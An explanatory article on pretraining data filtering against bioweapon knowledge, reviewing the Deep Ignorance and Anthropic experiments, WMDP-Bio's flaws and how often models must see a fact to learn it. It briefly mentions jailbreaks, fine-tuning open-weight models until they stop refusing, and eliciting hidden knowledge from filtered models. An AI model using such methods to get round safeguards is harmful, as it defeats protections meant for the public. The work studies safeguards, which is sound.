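# Would removing bioweapon content from AI training data keep models from knowing about pathogens and how deadly they are?

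## What a filter removes and what it means for a model to know something

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen documents from a language model's training text before training begins, so that the model never learns from them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their factual knowledge from an enormous collection of web pages, books and scientific papers. A small part of that collection deals with biological weapons, or with expert biology that someone could misuse to build one. In August 2025, two teams published experiments in which they removed such text and trained models on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI (a non-profit that builds open models), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) published *Enhancing Model Safety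 through Pretraining Data Filtering* on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic.

Supporters see filtering as a way to keep dangerous expertise out of a model altogether. Some critics doubt that it can work, because a model can infer so much from the remaining text. Others would rather leave the knowledge in and control who may use it. A more basic worry underlies all three positions, which is that a model trained on filtered data might not know what a pathogen is, or that some pathogens kill.

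### How prediction becomes knowledge

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable next time. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 500 billion tokens from roughly 410 million web documents, then on another 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and question-and-answer exercises.

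A language model learns facts because they help it predict the next token in its training text. A model trained on no text about rabies could still use grammar to predict that an adjective is likely to follow "Without treatment, rabies is almost always", and might give "fatal" a probability of 1%. After training on thousands of pages about the disease, it might give 90%. The standard measure of error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In this example, the loss falls from about 4.6 to about 0.1. A model "knows" that rabies kills if it gives the true continuation a higher probability than false ones, however the sentence is phrased.

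Repetition strongly affects what a model learns. A fact that appears in thousands of documents moves the parameters in the same direction thousands of times, while a detail from one virology paper may move them only once. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits scientific knowledge because such knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. If they are right, filtering would be poorly suited to removing the fact that infectious diseases kill people, because that fact is spread across far more documents.

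Most other safeguards act after pretraining. Developers train a finished model to refuse certain requests, or apply unlearning, which changes the model so that it no longer shows knowledge it has acquired. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same experiments for general readers, argues for acting earlier because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge is of little help to an attacker even if its refusals fail completely.

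### Four things a model might know

Whether a filtered model would know about pathogens may depend on which of three kinds of knowledge is meant. The first is common knowledge of disease, such as that smallpox, Ebola and anthrax exist, roughly how infections spread, and how many people the 1918 influenza killed. Encyclopedias, newspapers and schoolbooks carry all of it. The second is ordinary biology and medicine, such as how cells divide or how a vaccine prepares the immune system, which university courses and medical reference books cover. The third is specialised dual-use knowledge, expert biology that serves medicine and defence but could also help someone cause harm. It appears mostly in research papers, and it is what the designers of a bioweapons filter want to remove.

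Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, drew a similar map for the test that both filtering teams later used. General biology, such as the schoolbook line about mitochondria, is at one end, and they want models to keep it. Actual instructions for a weapon are at the other end. Expert-level virology lies between, and they plan to prevent models from giving the instructions by removing the expertise the instructions depend on. The map has no separate place for the bare fact that a disease is deadly, but that fact plainly belongs with the knowledge to keep.

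The boundary between hazardous and ordinary biology is less clear in practice. When Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to a 7-billion-parameter model, its score in college biology barely changed, from 65.3% to 64.6%, but its score in introductory virology fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. They considered this a flaw in the method. Unlearning is a different operation from filtering, but anyone who builds a filter also has to decide which virology to remove, and in virology ordinary medicine overlaps with specialised knowledge.

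Practical laboratory skill is a fourth thing, and text conveys only part of it. A written protocol can list steps and a forum post can explain why an experiment failed, but people learn much of the craft by doing the work and watching others do it. Li and colleagues say that their questions cover some of this tacit knowledge, including the kind needed to troubleshoot experiments. But a written question can test only the part that someone has put into words, and a filter can remove only that part, because the rest was never in the training text.

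### How a filter chooses

The simplest filter is a list of words. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model read 15,231 research papers on sensitive biology and extract technical terms, leaving out words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "pandemic", "lockdown" and "coronavirus". A second pass discarded terms with little bearing on biological risk. The team then kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled papers were in sensitive ones, which left 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document containing two or more of them, about 8.4% of the web documents. The list was still broad. A random sample of a hundred terms includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and, despite the instruction to leave out common pandemic words, "coronaviruses".

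A trained classifier makes finer distinctions but takes more computing power to run. It is a smaller model that learns from labelled examples and gives each document a score. The developer sets a threshold and discards every document that scores above it. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs on 198,184 documents and, in some versions of the filter, used it to review the documents the word list had flagged. They set the threshold low, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, because they preferred to remove too much than too little. That removed about 5% of the documents in the second, more scientific phase of training, while a threshold of 0.5 removed about 2%.

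Chen and colleagues compared six ways of spotting harmful text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that needed the least computation measured how densely a document mentions names from a list. Another compared two models' loss on each document. If a model specialised in harmful text predicts a document much better than an ordinary model does, the document probably resembles harmful text. Asking a large general-purpose model to judge each document gave the best results on artificial test documents, but it took too much computation to run over the whole collection. It also performed worse than hoped as a second check on real training text, possibly because real documents differ from the artificial ones.

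Both teams removed whole documents. This is simple, but it discards all the harmless text in a long article that has one sensitive paragraph. A finer filter can delete or mask single words or passages and leave the rest, but this requires many more decisions, each of which can go wrong.

Precision and recall measure how well any of these filters works. Precision is the share of removed text that deserved removal. Recall is the share of text deserving removal that the filter removed.

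| Invented filter | Documents removed | Of these, deserving removal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 800 | 98 | 98/800 = 12% | 98/100 = 98% |
| Word list, then classifier | 120 | 90 | 90/120 = 75% | 90/100 = 90% |

The word list misses only two sensitive documents but removes 702 harmless ones. Adding the classifier reduces the harmless losses to 30 but lets ten sensitive documents through. Missing sensitive documents (low recall) leaves specialised knowledge in the training text, while removing harmless ones (low precision) takes out ordinary medicine and, to a small extent, common knowledge of disease.

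On labelled test documents, the real word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set. Its precision on the open web is probably lower, because more than a third of the test documents were sensitive, and the proportion on the web is likely far smaller. If one web document in a hundred should be removed, a list that removes 8.4% of documents could not have a precision above 12%, even with perfect recall. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the real training collection, which would have meant labelling many documents, but they say their filters probably remove many harmless texts.

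The published samples support this. Even after the classifier's review, the filter removed a news item on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. It also removed a popular article on the nine deadliest viruses that gave the death rate for Ebola. So a filter aimed at expert virology also removes some text about how deadly pathogens are. Whether a model then lacks a given fact depends on how many other documents state it.

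### How researchers measure what a model knows

One way to measure what a trained model knows about a subject is to compute its average loss on text about that subject. Researchers often report this as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The method needs no test questions and works on any text. But it measures style as well as knowledge, so a model can improve its score by learning the phrasing of medical papers without getting their facts right.

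Multiple-choice tests come closer to what people mean by knowing. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so only the part of a score above 25% is evidence of knowledge. Chen and colleagues calculate their results this way. A drop from 45% to 35%, for example, removes half of the model's score above chance. On a test of about 900 questions, guessing will usually score within three points of 25%, so differences smaller than that mean little.

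A test that shows the answer options also measures skill at taking tests. To avoid this, researchers can use a format called cloze, in which they give the model only the question. They then calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers separately, correcting for length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice. Because the options never appear together, the model cannot pick one by comparing them.

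All these tests are closed-book, meaning the model can use only what it learned in training. An open-book test gives the model a text containing the answer, so it measures reading more than memory.

### WMDP-Bio and its flaws

The usual test in this field is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. A public test of how to build a biological weapon would itself be dangerous, so Li and colleagues designed the benchmark to test proxy knowledge. This is harmless expert knowledge that tends to accompany the dangerous kind because it is a precursor to it, closely related to it or a component of it. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The full WMDP benchmark cost over $200,000 to make. The original paper reports 1,520 biology questions. The version now in use has 1,273, according to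 *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

The questions fall under six headings:

- virology with both beneficial and harmful uses
- the history of biological weapons and bioterrorism
- methods for reconstructing and editing viruses
- published research on making existing pathogens more dangerous
- viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into a patient's cells in gene therapy
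- developments that could widen access to pathogens

Much of this is legitimate science. Viral vectors alone account for 345 questions in the original count. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these vectors are valuable to medicine but argue that the general public has little need for the details.

The evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge is decent but limited. While writing the test, the team set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. It gave them to two models, before and after unlearning, and each model scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones. However, this check covered only two models and one unlearning method, and the withheld questions were also multiple-choice. Li and colleagues claim only that a low score suggests a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score does not make a model dangerous,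 because the model may be unable to combine what it knows. They also warn that many questions come from open-access papers that models have probably read, so a right answer may come from memory rather than understanding.

The worse problem is that a model can do well on WMDP-Bio without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, probably because people who write test questions add qualifications to the right answer to make it strictly correct. Their model trained on the unfiltered collection scored 52.8%, less than seven points higher. They also gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and all three chose correctly at least half the time. A model that knows no biology could therefore score in the forties on the full test.

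The team then dropped the 405 questions that all three of those models had guessed correctly. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model's score fell to 43.2%. In the cloze format, which suits 1,076 of the questions, it fell to 36.3%. The same model was tested each time, so readers need to know which version of WMDP-Bio a score comes from. The team also checked whether filtered models might score low because they had seen fewer multiple-choice exercises. Training on nearly 99,000 extra exercises raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by about two points each, so that explanation is unlikely.

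None of the six headings covers whether diseases are deadly. Li and colleagues left out general biology because they wanted developers to preserve that knowledge, so a model could score at chance on WMDP-Bio and still state correctly that Ebola kills. General exams only partly fill this gap. O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and reported separate scores for high-school and college biology and for the 53 subjects outside biology. They excluded virology and medical genetics from both scores because those subjects overlap with WMDP-Bio. MMLU's clinical subjects are among the 53, but they have little effect on a score that also covers law, history and mathematics, so neither score shows directly whether a model still understands infectious disease.

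## The case for filtering: experiments that removed bioweapon-related text

Supporters of filtering argue that a model cannot reveal what it never learned. Refusal training and screening users' questions both leave the knowledge in the model. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude from this that suppressing knowledge this way is fragile.

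Advocates of filtering worry most about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how people use it and fix a safeguard that fails. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies, and anyone with a copy can fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) until it stops refusing harmful requests. Users sometimes do this by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose.

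Chen and colleagues work at Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models on its own servers, and they reach the same conclusion by a different argument. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of rules on severe risks, commits it to limiting the spread of harmful information by its models. Unlearning often fails to remove such information completely or damages other abilities. Chen and colleagues also consider conditional training, in which a developer labels each training document as good or bad and later has the model write only like the good ones. The model still learns the harmful material, so a jailbreak might bring it out.

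### How far the intended ignorance goes

Neither team wants a model with no knowledge of disease. In the version of their paper published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their filter with invented sentences. One begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen, and the filter removes it. Another advises people to cover their coughs to avoid spreading pathogens. The word list flags that sentence because it contains "pathogens", but the classifier then keeps it. The classifier's training examples of text to keep included papers from a collection of 66,360 on general biology.

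O'Brien and colleagues drew the same line in a side experiment that went beyond removing text. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to rewrite thousands of papers on sensitive biology so that the expert content became false. For one version, they told Claude to leave common knowledge alone and change only material at college level or above. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the training text, expecting a model with false beliefs to be even less useful to an attacker than an ignorant one. But on most of their tests, the false papers raised the filtered models' scores more often than they lowered them, perhaps because text that resembled real biology helped the models guess. The team returned to simply removing text as the better method.

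O'Brien and colleagues limit their claim to knowledge, as opposed to behaviour. They tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that Maini and colleagues had earlier trained with and without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it complied more readily when the prompt contained examples of compliance. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs no precise facts to be rude or to go along with a bad request, so it can pick up such behaviour from almost any text. If so, filtering should work better against expert virology, because that knowledge is precise and rare.

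Several large developers, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models, have said that they filter harmful content from their training text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained what it removed, how much, or what effect the removal had. To measure that effect, researchers have to train at least two models that differ only in their training text, which is expensive.

### The two filters and the models

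O'Brien and colleagues combined their word list and classifier in two main ways. The strong filter removes every document that the list flags, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the first phase of training (about 35 million) and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter does the same in the first phase, but in the second it removes only the flagged documents that the classifier confirms, which came to 4.96% of that phase's documents.

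The "weak" filter is therefore weak only in a relative sense. The first phase supplied 500 of the 550 billion tokens, and both filters screened it using only the word list, without a classifier. Either filter would have removed a public health leaflet about coughs from that phase if it contained two listed terms.

The team had to keep everything else equal to attribute a difference in scores to the missing text. All the models had the same design and settings and trained on the same number of tokens. The filtered models reached that number by going through the remaining documents slightly more than once. For the weak filter, the team also replaced the documents removed from the second phase with ones that the list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same. Other researchers can check the comparison because the models are public.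 EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the unfiltered model's download page, lists it with the strong-filter and weak-filter models among those the team studied most.

A filter's effect can be measured only if the model would have learned the material without it, so O'Brien and colleagues put more science than usual into the second phase of training. Research papers supplied 23% of its tokens and Wikipedia 7%, while web pages and exercises made up most of the rest. They trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, and used the rest of their computing budget on more filters. Training one model took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the training runs cost $476,000.

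The filter added little to the computation needed for training. The team estimated the computation for training one model as 8.32 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With 6.86 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, this is about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The most computationally demanding version of the filter, which used the classifier in both phases, needed 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% of that. The weak filter needed 0.61%. About half of the 0.83% went into rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would learn to recognise sensitive biology outside research papers. The count excludes the word list, which runs on ordinary processors and needs very little computation.

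Filtering would probably take a smaller share of compute for larger models. The compute needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, while training compute grows with the amount of text multiplied by the number of parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same text, would need the same filtering but about ten times the training compute, so the filter's share would fall below 0.1%.

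### What the filtered models scored

The team trained one model without a filter and four with different combinations of the list and the classifier. They tested all five closed-book on the two cleaned versions of WMDP-Bio and on four tests of general ability.

| Filter in first phase | Filter in second phase | WMDP-Bio, cleaned multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
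|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| List (strong filter) | List | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| List (weak filter) | List and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

To correct roughly for guessing, suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions and picks at random among four options on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 25%)/75%. By this estimate, the unfiltered model could answer about 24% of the cleaned multiple-choice questions without guessing, the strong-filter model about 14% and the weak-filter model about 12%. In the cloze format, the estimates are about 15% for the unfiltered model and about 2% for the weak-filter model, while the strong-filter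 model scored slightly below chance.

In the cloze format, the filtered models performed no better than guessing. On multiple choice they still scored nine to twelve points above chance, too much to be luck on 868 questions. They may have retained some specialised knowledge or been good at ruling out unlikely options. The second explanation seems more likely because their cloze scores were near chance, and O'Brien and colleagues suspected the same when another of their attacks raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores.

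However, the cloze format is also harder than multiple choice. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta that is slightly larger than the filtered models, scored 64.6% on the cleaned multiple-choice questions and 46.3% in the cloze format. A model with some knowledge could score near 25% in cloze, so the filtered models' scores do not show that they knew nothing.

Filtering also lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the 405 questions that the team discarded as guessable. The unfiltered model got 73.3% of them right, the weak-filter model 56.8% and the strong-filter model 49.1%. Filtering should have made little difference if these questions measured only skill at taking tests, so knowing some biology probably helps a model guess which option sounds right. On the full test, including these questions, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%. The weak-filter model scored 41.2% and the strong-filter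 model 39.9%, both lower than the score from always picking the longest answer.

O'Brien and colleagues had never trained these models to refuse questions, so refusals do not explain the wrong answers. They also tried to draw out hidden knowledge by putting sixteen solved questions in the prompt and, separately, by searching for a string of characters that would push the model towards correct answers. The filtered models' cloze scores in particular stayed low. Retraining the filtered models on hundreds of millions of tokens of sensitive papers raised their scores, but not to the unfiltered model's level. However, when the prompt included a text containing the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

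The differences among the four filters are too small to rank them. The strong filter has the lowest cloze score and the weak filter the lowest multiple-choice score, but on tests of this length the gaps could be due to chance. It seems more important that the model whose data was filtered by the classifier in both phases scored about as low as the others. If a more precise filter keeps a model equally ignorant, a developer has no reason to use the word list, which discards a large amount of harmless text.

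All four filters are limited by having been aimed at the test. O'Brien and colleagues extracted the word list from papers collected by the makers of WMDP-Bio, including the papers those makers used to write the questions. The results show that developers who have thousands of labelled examples of what they want a model not to know can largely keep it from learning that material. They don't establish how well a filter works when nobody has such a collection, or when the dangerous knowledge differs from what the test covers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they took the existing test as their target and did not try to define where acceptable biology ends.

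### General knowledge and ordinary medicine

Removing a twelfth of the documents in the first phase changed the general scores surprisingly little. The MMLU score fell by 0.1 points with the weak filter and 1.7 points with the strong one. The larger drop is about 9% of the unfiltered model's score above chance. The average of the four general tests rose or fell by less than two points.

Some of the averages went up, mainly because of LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47.1% on it and the weak-filter model 54.1%. This difference is not good evidence that filtering helps, because what appears to be the same unfiltered model scores 51.9% in another of the team's tables, so scores on this test vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the filter.

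Ordinary biology is more relevant to what a filtered model knows about disease, but there is less published evidence on it. O'Brien and colleagues plotted the scores in high-school and college biology on a bar chart without printing the values. They describe the effect of filtering on general abilities as minor, but their statement that it caused no apparent net loss refers to abilities outside biology.

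The removed documents suggest that a filtered model would lose some knowledge a doctor or medical student might want it to have. Most documents removed from the second phase were research papers, and the random samples include a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease and a study of blood cells from patients with hepatitis B. The classifier also confirmed the removal of an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics and an exercise about making amoxicillin work against resistant bacteria.

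The team's labeling instructions partly explain this. To get training examples for the classifier, the team had a language model label about 75,000 web documents as sensitive or not. They told it to label borderline cases as sensitive and to lean toward that label for technical text about COVID-19. The classifier presumably learned to do the same, and its very low threshold made it flag even more text.

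In a less cautious version of the filter, O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold to 0.5, so the filter removed a document flagged by the word list only if the classifier judged it more likely sensitive than not. This version removed 0.94% of the documents in the first phase, compared with 8.42% for the list alone, so the classifier cleared almost nine in ten of the documents the list had flagged. If its judgements are right, the list's precision on the open web is about 11%, well below its 44% on labelled test documents. However, they don't report the classifier's own precision or recall.

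O'Brien and colleagues did not test whether the filtered models know that Ebola and rabies kill people. The models probably do, because about 375 million documents remained in the first phase, and the filter kept any document with no more than one listed term, even if it discussed deaths. The researchers write that the small effect on general scores surprised them, and that they now worry more about removing too little than too much. Their scores support this for general knowledge, but they have hardly tested medical knowledge.

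### Anthropic's six classifiers

Chen and colleagues tried to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their results do not show the effect of removing only the text on biological weapons. They put most of their effort into the classifier and compared six methods that differed greatly in cost.

Two of the six used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, to judge each document against a written description of harmful content, each with a different emphasis. A third trained a much smaller language model on labelled examples. The fourth compared the losses of a specialised and an ordinary model, as described earlier. The last two needed very little computation. One was a simple program that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, and the other counted names from a list.

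Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high. O'Brien and colleagues' word list had 58% precision and 98% recall on one of its test sets, which gives an F1 of 0.73. The better of the two Claude prompts reached 0.96 and the small trained model 0.94, although on different documents. Chen and colleagues left out the list of names because they had designed it to catch only certain kinds of harm.

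The documents behind these scores were written by Claude. The harmless ones were answers to MMLU questions in chemistry and biology. To produce the harmful ones, a version of Claude without the usual refusals answered questions from the WMDP benchmark. A classifier that can tell these two sets apart may still misclassify a rambling forum thread or a long review article.

On the real training collection, the team used the small model for the first pass because it needed less compute. They tried also flagging documents with the list of names, but this did not consistently improve the results. They separately tried having Claude check the documents the small model had flagged. A model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, even though the two-step filter should have been the most accurate.

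Chen and colleagues also suggest that the idea of harm is too subtle to convey in a short prompt. Either this or the mismatch between real and artificial documents could explain a filter having no effect. It is harder to see how removing text could teach a model more about the same subject, but the increase was small and may be only chance variation between training runs. The team chose to use the small trained model alone. They read samples of what it had flagged and found the kind of content they had meant to remove.

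They then trained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of documents in each. They varied the classifier's threshold to remove more or less text and measured how each setting affected the models' abilities. Natural science, tested with MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, was the first ability to decline under an aggressive filter. This is the clearest sign in either study that filtering too much risks weakening a model's knowledge of ordinary biology. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss in natural science, general knowledge, mathematics, computer code or ordinary prose.

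### Where the 33% comes from

At that threshold, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a reduction of 33%, although the difference is only 2.9 percentage points. The larger figure counts only the points above chance:

- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- Share that remains: 5.8 / 8.7 = 67%, a reduction of 33%

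This is a reasonable way to measure the reduction, but it divides one small number by another, so small errors in either can noticeably change the result. The team gives each accuracy a margin of 0.4 points. If these margins are independent standard errors, the reduction is probably between 28% and 39%. The filter very likely had a real effect, but 33% is only a rough estimate of its size.

By the earlier formula, a model that scores 33.7% can answer about 12 questions in 100 without guessing, and one that scores 30.8% can answer about 8. Filtering therefore reduced the number by roughly four, leaving two-thirds of the few questions that the unfiltered model could answer.

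O'Brien and colleagues' results look much stronger. Filtering removed half the score above chance on the cleaned multiple-choice questions and nearly all of it in the cloze format. Part of the gap comes from the cleaning, which Chen and colleagues do not report doing. On the full, uncleaned WMDP-Bio, the weak filter removed 42% of the score above chance and the strong filter 46%, fairly close to Chen and colleagues' 33%. O'Brien and colleagues also let their filters remove a lot of harmless text and built their word list from the test's own sources. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that preserved the harmless abilities, and they do not report what share of the text it removed.

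Neither experiment shows what filtering would do to a model that knows a great deal. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized, and its score began close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model knew roughly 24% of the cleaned questions by the same measure, while Llama 3.1 8B knew roughly 53%. A larger model trained on more text might learn more from the few sensitive documents that a filter misses, or work out more from the ordinary biology that remains. The effect might also stay the same, or filtering might remove more knowledge from a more capable model. O'Brien and colleagues list training larger filtered models and measuring how the effect changes with size as future work.

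## The case against: deadly disease is described everywhere, and gaps can be inferred

Sceptics doubt that a filter can keep a model ignorant of pathogens. They argue that so many documents mention that diseases kill people that a model will learn it from whatever text the filter leaves. They also argue that, because disease is so closely connected to the rest of biology, a model can infer missing facts from related ones that remain.

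There is strong reason to expect that a filtered model will still know pathogens are deadly, because so many documents repeat it. But the same research shows that models rarely learn a detail that only a few documents contain. Sceptics who argue that a filtered model would also recover specialised knowledge have to rely mostly on the model's ability to infer it, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

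### Text that no bioweapon filter targets

History books describe the Black Death and the smallpox epidemics that followed European ships to the Americas. Newspapers printed daily death counts during the COVID-19 pandemic, medical websites list symptoms that need hospital care, and novels describe invented plagues that kill most of humanity. A model trained on thousands of biographies ending in tuberculosis will also learn to predict a death soon after the disease is mentioned, even if no biography explains that it is dangerous.

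A bioweapon filter looks for technical language, and most writing about deadly disease has little. The word-list filter that O'Brien and colleagues used lets through any page with only one listed term. It is unclear whether pages with exactly two also get through, because they write in four places that the filter flags a document with "two or more" terms, but in a fifth they write "more than two".

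A schoolbook page on how the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people might contain only one listed term, perhaps the scientific name of the bacterium, and would stay in the training text. A page that compares several deadly viruses is more likely to be removed, because the list includes names for whole groups of viruses, such as "filoviruses", the family that Ebola belongs to. The filter removed one such page, the article on the nine deadliest viruses.

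A developer who wanted to remove the common facts as well would have to delete a lot of text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took 100 trivia questions from each of several levels of popularity and deleted every document that seemed relevant to them from C4, a large collection of English web pages. That removed about 30% of the collection, even though there were only a few hundred questions.

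Their method deletes more than it needs to. It counts a document as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if the document mentions both Dante and Florence, whatever it says about them. When the team read 300 of the documents the method picked out, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some related information. Even a perfectly accurate method would probably have had to remove a large part of the web to keep a model from learning a few hundred popular facts.

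### How often a model has to read a fact

Kandpal and colleagues mainly studied how a model's knowledge depends on the number of relevant documents in its training text. They counted those documents for thousands of questions and then tested several families of models on the questions. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model, has 176 billion parameters. It correctly answered about 25% of the questions with ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, it was over four times as accurate as the smallest version, which has 560 million parameters.

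Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who answered a similar set of questions with the background text in front of them did best on those with the fewest relevant documents. The deletion experiment is stronger evidence. The team trained one model of 4.8 billion parameters on the full C4 collection and another on what remained after the deletions. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, because even the first had hardly learned those facts. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably lowered its scores a little, but that alone would not explain why the drop was concentrated in questions that originally had many relevant documents.

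Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied how a model changes each time it is trained on a fact. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, to the training text. In one version of the experiment, a passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each appearance raised the probability that the model gave to the correct words, but the gain faded as the model trained on other text, quickly at first and then more slowly.

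A model therefore learns a fact only if it reads it again before the gain from the previous reading has faded. If the gap between readings exceeds a limit that Chang and colleagues call the learnability threshold, the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. They inferred this threshold by extending the curves they had measured, and they expect it to differ between kinds of facts, so it is a well-supported hypothesis rather than a measured constant.

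Two of their other results help explain why common knowledge of disease should be hard to remove. The model tended to forget a fact more slowly when each exposure worded it differently, and thousands of writers have described smallpox in their own words. A model with 7 billion parameters also gained more from each exposure than one with 1 billion.

More recent studies agree that repetition matters. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models trained on about 97 million public educational web pages. They searched those pages for the answer to each question and used another language model to confirm that each page they found answered it. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with 51 or more such pages as on questions with one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered fewer than 1% of the questions by exact match and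 did not show this increase. The team suggests that these models lack the capacity to memorise the facts at all.

Models can also forget facts during training. *LMEnt* (2025) found that a model with a billion parameters learned some facts and forgot others throughout training, and relates this to how frequent each fact was. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studies finished models trained further on documents with updated facts. How often a person, place or thing had appeared in the earlier training text best predicted whether a model would learn the new facts about it. For some that had rarely appeared, no model learned the new facts.

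Model size and frequency can partly make up for each other. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes the chance that a model recalls something with a single S-shaped curve. If P is the number of parameters and S measures how common the topic is, the curve depends on this sum:

z = α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ

The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the curve to test results. The model has an even chance of recalling the fact when z is zero, which happens when log₁₀ S = −(α log₁₀ P + γ)/β. A model with ten times as many parameters can therefore recall topics that are 10^(α/β) times rarer. In a hypothetical case where α is half of β, the larger model would need only about a third as much text on a topic. The tests fit this pattern. Across ten models from four families, the larger ones correctly recalled scientific papers with fewer citations.

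A larger model could learn more from the documents a filter misses. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on questions that few of its training documents cover. That estimate extended a trend far beyond any existing model and assumed that training methods would stay the same. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reported that the largest models could answer very obscure questions that smaller ones could not.

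### How many copies a filter leaves

A filter's effect on a model's knowledge of a fact depends on how many documents state the fact and what share of them the filter finds. The table uses invented facts and assumes the worst case for common knowledge, in which the filter targets every document that mentions the fact.

| Invented fact | Documents stating it | Left at 98% recall | Left at 90% recall | Left at 50% recall |
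|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox killed millions of people | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| A textbook point about a family of viruses | 5,000 | 100 | 500 | 2,500 |
| A detail from one line of research | 40 | 0.8 | 4 | 20 |

A filter with 98% recall would still leave 20,000 copies of the common fact. O'Brien and colleagues' first training phase took about 119,000 steps, so the fact would appear about once every six steps, and a model would almost certainly learn it. In practice, far more copies would remain, because the filter does not target history books and old newspapers.

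The rare detail has about one copy left on average. If the filter misses each document independently, there is a 45% chance that no copy survives, a 36% chance that exactly one does and a 19% chance that two or more do. A model that reads the detail once in 119,000 steps will probably forget what it learned. By this arithmetic, the model retains the common fact because it is repeated often, but is likely to lose the rare detail, which is also a reason to expect filtering to succeed at its actual purpose.

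The weak point in the calculation is the 98% recall figure. O'Brien and colleagues measured their word list's recall on two sets of test documents. The first contained research papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The second added 1,027 sensitive web pages, but the team had drawn these from pages the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. Reported recall was 98.0% without the web pages and 98.2% with them, as expected if the list caught all 1,027.

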